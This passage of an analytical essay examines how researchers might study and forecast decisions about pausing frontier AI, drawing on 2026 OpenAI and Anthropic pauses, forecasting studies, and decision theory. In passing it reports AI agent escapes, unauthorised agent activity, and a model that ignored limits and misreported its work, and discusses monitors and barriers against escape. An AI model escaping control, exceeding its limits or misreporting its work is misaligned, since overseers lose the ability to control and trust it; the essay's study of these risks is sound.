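The February prediction still holds after these decisions if we read it narrowly, partly because the employee did not say how long a "significant" pause would be. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and the September one lasted less than two weeks. Anthropic's delay is closer to a counterexample because the company acted alone, but Amodei presented it as voluntary rather than required by the scaling policy. The delay does show that a company can slow down without having promised to, since Anthropic had removed a promise to pause in February and delayed the model in November.

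### What the decisions of 2026 can support

In 2026, two leading companies interrupted valuable work while rivals carried on, which is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. Their decisions are much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a year, or give up a model that it believed would win the race.

Self-reporting distorts the record of incidents as well as the explanations for them. Suppose two companies each have 20 escapes in a year and disclose every one they detect. If one detects 16 and the other detects two, the public may wrongly conclude that the more watchful company is more dangerous. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number depends partly on how hard OpenAI looked, so we can't compare it with a rival's figure without knowing how hard the rival looked.

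Commercial motives are hard to separate from concern about safety because they often favour the same choice. A model that ignores limits and misreports its work would annoy customers, so OpenAI had a business reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a willingness to pay for safety. Amodei described the delays as costly, and the company had gone public only 11 days before he announced them. But he also says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, so the company may recover some of that cost. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but points out that at other times it does not.

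The biggest limit is that OpenAI could stop, repair its systems and start again. Executives would not have that chance after an irreversible failure. Knowing this, they might stop sooner, or they might carry on in the hope of winning the race, as the teams in Intelligence Rising did.

Executives may also have no clear warning before an irreversible failure. In September, a monitor alerted OpenAI to a problem. Anthropic's February decision was harder in this respect because, nine months after tightening its safeguards against biological weapons, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high. Executives deciding whether to build a system that might permanently escape control could easily be in the same position. If so, Anthropic's revision may be a better guide to their choice than OpenAI's response to an alert, even though no incident prompted the revision.

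### Records that would make later study possible

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is one kind of record that researchers can already use. It preserves the wording of a goal that the company set on 19 February, to build a method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards that would match the combined efforts of outside testers. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, and it reports finishing on 6 October. Because the archive keeps the original wording, the company can't quietly make the goal easier afterwards. But "moderate confidence" is too vague to score. If Anthropic had written 60 per cent, and had given a probability for each of 30 other goals, outsiders could check whether it tends to be overconfident. They would also need someone other than Anthropic to judge whether it had met each goal.

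Records of decisions are scarcer. The table suggests what would help most in each case.

| Decision | What outsiders know about the options | Most useful missing record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise, February | It rejected looser safeguards and a later change | Earlier drafts, with staff objections |
| OpenAI pauses, August | It moved resources to safety work | Minutes from 20 July onwards |
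| OpenAI pauses, September | It stopped more than the affected run | Who received the alert, and who could stop the run |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | It weighed persistence against staying within limits | The pass mark, dated before the tests |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | It chose six weeks | Other delays considered, with estimated costs |
| Six companies sign the accord | They accepted voluntary commitments | Changes the companies asked for |

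Risk estimates are most valuable if each person writes one before the meeting. Suppose five executives privately put the chance of another escape at 2, 5, 5, 20 and 40 per cent, then agree unanimously to resume training. A historian who had only the minutes would not know that one executive had thought an escape 20 times as likely as another had. With the estimates, the historian could ask whether the most worried executive changed her mind, lost the argument or said nothing.

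Anthropic also plans to create centralised records of all its critical AI development activities and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by people or AI systems. These records could be very useful to historians if the company keeps them and eventually lets outsiders read them. However, people who expect prosecutors, journalists or an AI monitor to read their notes may write less, or have their important discussions off the record.

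Aviation has partly overcome people's reluctance to disclose mistakes. American pilots can report their own errors confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. AI companies could similarly deposit sealed minutes with an independent archive, which would open them after ten years. The archive should also hold proposals to pause that executives rejected, since these rarely become public.

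## What must a method do when there is no close precedent?

Better records of decisions about AI would help historians and let researchers test methods for predicting decisions. No government is known to have ordered a strike against a superintelligence project, so researchers can only test a method for predicting such a strike on other decisions that people have already made. A method that does badly on those deserves little trust for a decision without precedent.

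### Testing a method on past decisions

A theory of decisions has to rule out some outcomes, and its supporters should name them before they look at the evidence. "Competition makes AI companies reckless" fits every outcome if its supporters can dismiss any pause as too short to matter. A better version is that no leading company will delay training its next model by more than 30 days while a rival is within three months of overtaking it, unless an incident forces it to. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 would count against that version if a rival was that close.

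The people making the predictions also shouldn't know what happened, since almost any decision looks predictable afterwards. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, used eight real conflicts that were obscure or disguised, including a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover bid and nations preparing for war. Participants read about each conflict and chose from three to six possible decisions. Experts were right 32 per cent of the time and students 29 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Experts with at least five years' experience did slightly worse than those with less.

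Some methods did better on the same conflicts. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts for similar past cases, and an administrator derived forecasts from them. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the time among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasts from role play by students were right 62 per cent of the time. Green found that game theorists did no better than chance.

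That is encouraging for wargames and for careful historical analogies, but eight conflicts is a very small sample. Experts were right about the nurses 73 per cent of the time and never right about the takeover, so a different choice of conflicts could have changed the averages a lot. If we used a method to make one prediction for each conflict, at least five would have to be right before we could be fairly confident that the method beat guessing. Someone guessing would get at least four right about 16 per cent of the time, and at least five about 4 per cent. Most of the conflicts were about pay or business, and only one was between nations. Four of the eight expert forecasts for that conflict were right.

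Researchers could give forecasters the information that a company's executives had before a decision and ask what the company would do. Decisions that companies have not yet made public would be better test cases than OpenAI's pause of September 2026, which too many people already know about. Researchers could disguise OpenAI as a maker of medical devices that finds a dangerous fault, but that would remove whatever is special about decisions on AI.

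### Which assumptions matter, and where the evidence stops

A method can pass such tests and still depend on an assumption that is false for advanced AI. Climate researchers have a way of looking for such assumptions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and economy from published work, derived policies from them, and compared how the policies performed across a range of possible futures. Allowing for doubt about the models favoured faster cuts in emissions.

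Modellers of an AI race could do the same. They might assume two states or three, one decision or many, a lasting advantage for the winner or a temporary one, and a 5 or 15 per cent risk from racing. Those four choices give 16 versions of the model. If a mutual pause is the best policy only in the versions with two states, readers need to know that before they apply the result to a world with several AI powers. But even if a pause is best in 15 of the 16 versions, it isn't necessarily 94 per cent likely to be right, because the modellers chose which versions to include.

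Researchers should also limit a claim to the conditions they tested. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment supports a claim about snap judgements. Applying that claim to a president with an hour and a room full of advisers requires the further assumption that time and advice make little difference. Stating this assumption separately lets readers reject it without rejecting the experiment. A complete ban on going beyond tested conditions would leave nothing to say about superintelligence.

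### Breaking an unprecedented event into steps

Decomposition means dividing an unprecedented event into steps that resemble past events. Suppose we want to know whether officials would shut down a dangerous AI system that hospitals and power grids relied on. They would have to recognise the danger, have the authority to act, accept the disruption, and get others to carry out the order.

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with examples from history, biology and business, which could help when there is no close precedent. In some of the examples, people keep a bad system because replacing it would be too disruptive. Hospitals keep error-prone electronic record systems because billing and scheduling depend on them, and air traffic authorities patch ageing software because they can't ground every flight while they replace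 it.

Miller also describes how OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Officials who ordered a company to shut down a valuable AI system might have the same difficulty.

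Good evidence for every step still doesn't tell us how likely the whole event is. Say that precedents put each of the four steps in a shutdown at 80 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

If one cause, such as a determined president, produces all four steps or none, the chance that all four happen is 80 per cent. If no two steps ever fail together, it is 20 per cent. To choose between these figures, we need to know how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened. Hospital managers who keep bad software are a poor guide to these probabilities, because they have not been warned that the software may soon be impossible to switch off.

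People also tend to judge a sequence of steps badly. Green and Armstrong cite research showing that when people consider an outcome several stages away, they treat their best guesses about the early stages as certain. Someone who did that here might say 80 per cent when the right answer was 41. People can also estimate too low if they overlook other routes to the same result, such as the company shutting the system down before officials had agreed on anything.

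We can't estimate the probabilities from Miller's catalogue, because he selected cases in which things went wrong. A reader objected that he had left out the many successful defences, noting that most governments are not controlled by their own troops, and Miller agreed that including them would have made the article stronger. Another reader traced one of the article's examples, a Soviet nail factory that made useless nails to meet its targets, to a 1954 satirical cartoon. The catalogue is good evidence that each kind of failure can happen, but much weaker evidence that they would all happen together in one AI system.

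### When several methods agree

Triangulation means comparing the results of several methods whose likely errors differ. Suppose three methods each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Suppose three methods each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Following the majority raises accuracy to 78.4 per cent, and when all three agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. But if the methods always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, and their agreement adds nothing. A majority can even do worse than a single method. If each mistake is made by exactly two of the methods, those two outvote the third, and the majority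 is right only 55 per cent of the time.

Researchers can check whether methods make the same errors by comparing them on past cases. In Green and Armstrong's test, experts and students both did badly on the takeover and on a protest by artists, and both did best on the nurses' dispute. The students would have been a poor check on the experts, even though the two groups worked separately.

Methods for studying decisions about AI may share assumptions as well as errors. The table lists some of them.

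| Assumption | Methods that may share it | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Each government acts as one person | Race models, simulations with language models | Replace each leader with a divided group |
| The arrival of AGI is easy to recognise | Theories of preventive war, many crisis games | Give players conflicting reports about it |
| Chinese leaders think as Western analysts expect | Wargames, forecasts, language models | Have Chinese researchers run the same study |
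| Cold War theories describe AI rivalry | Historical analogies, wargames, language models trained on those theories | Use cases from outside the Cold War |

A researcher who finds that a wargame, a formal model and a language model all predict escalation should ask whether a single false belief about AGI could make all three wrong. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

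Having several independent arguments is especially valuable when someone claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that the argument contains a serious mistake may be much larger than the calculated probability of the disaster.

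Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

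A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety study for an American particle accelerator, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion a year. That calculation took about 30 steps. With a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent. Five years after the accelerator started running, two other researchers noticed that the safety argument left out the effect now known as the anthropic shadow. They corrected for it and still found that the risk was tiny.

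For AI, this point applies mainly to people who are very confident that it is safe. In the forecasting study that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that their reasoning is badly flawed, and that the risk is 5 per cent if it is. The estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.0012 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.006,

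or about 0.6 per cent, five times the sceptics' figure. The same correction lowers very high estimates. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of catastrophe, but accepts a 10 per cent chance that the argument is flawed and a 20 per cent risk if it is, should say about 91 per cent. It makes less difference to estimates in the middle. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to the worry that tiny probabilities could be used to prohibit almost anything, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

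The weak point in the formula is the risk if the argument is wrong, since nobody can say much about it. A critic who could choose that number freely could make almost anything look dangerous. Ord and colleagues consider someone who fears that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They answer that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two fears cancel out. AI is a harder case because there are plausible ways for both developing it and delaying it to do great harm.

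A better response to a doubtful argument is to add another that would fail for different reasons. A later study argued that any black holes produced at the Large Hadron Collider would quickly decay. If they did not, they could be dangerous only if they could lose their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A company claiming that its model cannot escape could likewise try to show that the model lacks the ability, that the barriers would hold even if it had the ability, and that staff could stop it if the barriers failed. But these arguments would be less independent than the physicists' if the company had used the same model to write the tests and check the barriers.

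### Choosing without a reliable prediction

Officials often have to decide before researchers have settled such questions. Under deep uncertainty, analysts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that ignoring deep uncertainty leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on assumptions, or to overconfident plans that fail when their assumptions prove wrong.

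*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using several models, learning as events unfold and looking for robust solutions. In robust decision making, analysts test each option in many plausible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. They prefer an option that does reasonably well in most futures to one that is best in a single expected future.

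Minimax regret is one way to compare options. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines regret as how much worse an option does in a given situation than the best option would have done. The decision-maker finds each option's largest possible regret and chooses the option with the smallest one. The following table uses invented values for a government deciding how fast to develop AI.

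| Option | Value if AI is easy to control | Value if AI is hard to control | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 100 | −100 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Slow down and add checks | 70 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Halt | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Slowing down has the smallest maximum regret. A government that wanted the best worst case would halt instead, because halting guarantees 20. Choosing the option with the best worst case is called maximin, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse it with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases.

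The table can also help a government that is willing to use rough probabilities. Slowing down has the highest expected value if the chance that AI is hard to control is between about 21 and 83 per cent. Two advisers who put that chance at 30 and 70 per cent can therefore support the same policy without settling their disagreement.

However, adding an option that minimax regret rejects can change which of the other options it favours. Suppose officials add a permanent ban worth −100 if AI is easy to control and 120 if it is hard. The ban has a maximum regret of 200, so they reject it. But its high value if AI is hard to control raises the maximum regret of slowing down to 110 and that of halting to only 100, so the rule now favours a halt, even though the values of slowing down and halting have not changed. Anyone using the rule should check whether the answer depends on an option that nobody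 would choose.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers ordinary cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to uncertain, safety-critical decisions about frontier AI. It also notes that robust decision making and similar techniques remain largely untested for such decisions. These techniques help officials see what their choice depends on, but someone still has to decide which futures to include and how bad each one would be.

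### The value of waiting, and its cost

People cannot revise an irreversible decision when they learn more. *Metis AI* (2026) traces this idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping the ability to act differently when new information arrives has value. A calculation that treats the decision as now or never omits this value.

A company that publishes the complete files of an AI model can't recall the copies. Suppose publication has an 80 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing harm worth 300. Publishing now has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20, so it seems worthwhile. But if the company could wait a year, lose a tenth of the benefit and learn for certain whether the model was dangerous, it would publish only a safe one, and the expected value would be 0.8 × 90 = 72. If it learned nothing during the year,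 publishing after the delay would be worth only 72 − 60 = 12, so waiting is valuable here only because the company learns something.

The main objection to delay is that its harms can be irreversible too. A country that slows down may lose a lead it can never regain, and people may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Suppose the regret table included a future in which a careless rival overtakes any country that slows down or halts, making both options more than 120 worse than continuing at full speed. Continuing would then have the smallest maximum regret, reversing the table's result. Minimax regret does not account for how likely this future is, so the decision to include it could determine which option is chosen.

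The timing of a delay also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a period of rapid AI progress. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start reduces total accumulated risk by 0.117 on the model's scale. Later pauses help less, and from about month 16 a pause increases the risk. By then the AI already in use is dangerous, so pausing prolongs people's exposure to it, and there is less future risk for new safety research to reduce. If the company moves its computing power into safety research during the pause, the benefit of pausing in the first month more than doubles to 0.255, but the point at which a pause becomes harmful comes less than a month later. These dates depend on the model's assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that stronger AI could make later safety research more productive, which might make a later pause more valuable.

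*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping early because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. It favours conservative limits over the risk of passing a catastrophic threshold, and suggests that even a five-year pause might not be long enough. This argument is strong if a halt can be reversed but passing the threshold can't, and weaker if countries that halt could never recover from the delay. A plan could allow for both possibilities by slowing development now and stating in advance what evidence would justify a complete halt or a return to full speed.

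### Do decision-makers understand what they are deciding?

Such a plan is of little use if the person in charge doesn't understand its assumptions. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose making that understanding explicit so that others can examine it. They worry that people are making decisions under growing time pressure, and that AI can produce a convincing safety document that nobody properly understands.

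Under this proposal, experts first explain why the available analysis is good enough for a particular decision. The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which covers the safety argument, the AI system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to consider. She has to show that she can reason about each subject, explain it, predict how the conclusion would change, challenge it and revise it. She may rely on someone else's expertise if she says where she does so and why she trusts it. She also lists what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it.

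Barrett and colleagues tried this with an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Four team members worked on the case for 12 weeks, playing the experts and the decision-maker. They could not justify the original decision to deploy the agent, so they replaced it with a decision to invest in more controls and evidence. Writing the statements also made them admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. But they did not carry out the tests they had designed for the decision-maker, so the trial supports the claim that the exercise can improve an analysis more than the claim that it can measure a chief executive's understanding.

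In a large company, the chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to show that such a chain is trustworthy. An executive might also understand the risk, explain it perfectly, and still decide to race. Either way, the statements could be valuable to researchers as dated records of what executives expected.

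### Research that changes decisions

The trial changed the decision it was meant to assess. That helped an imaginary robotics company, but it is a problem for anyone trying to predict what real leaders will do. Green and Armstrong point out that decision-makers may act to avoid a predicted outcome, which makes it hard to learn whether the prediction was good. If a forecaster warns that a rival is likely to attack American data centres and the government protects them so well that no attack comes, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right when she made it.

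Predictions can also help bring about what they describe. Telling leaders that AI could decide the balance of power may make them more afraid of falling behind and more willing to race. In the framework for preventive war, it would also increase the loss they expect if a rival succeeds, making them more tempted to attack. If leaders later behave as the theory predicts, the theory itself may be part of the reason. Wargames carry the same risk when the players are officials or their advisers.

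Keeping quiet may not solve the problem, because company executives and campaigners will go on telling leaders that AI is decisive, and careful researchers might be the only people explaining how uncertain that is. Researchers can at least avoid presenting a possible advantage as an established one, and they should give the danger of losing control as much prominence as the danger of losing the race.

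Researchers can also measure their own influence on the decisions they study. Before an exercise, they could randomly give half the participants a briefing that says AGI would bring a lasting military advantage, and the other half one that says rivals would soon catch up. If the first group is much more willing to sabotage a rival's project, the briefing helps explain that choice. Forecasters could deposit a sealed prediction before they brief a government, and record what they told it and when. There are too few presidents to run the same experiment on them, but researchers could ask each of a president's advisers to write down a recommendation before and after the briefing.
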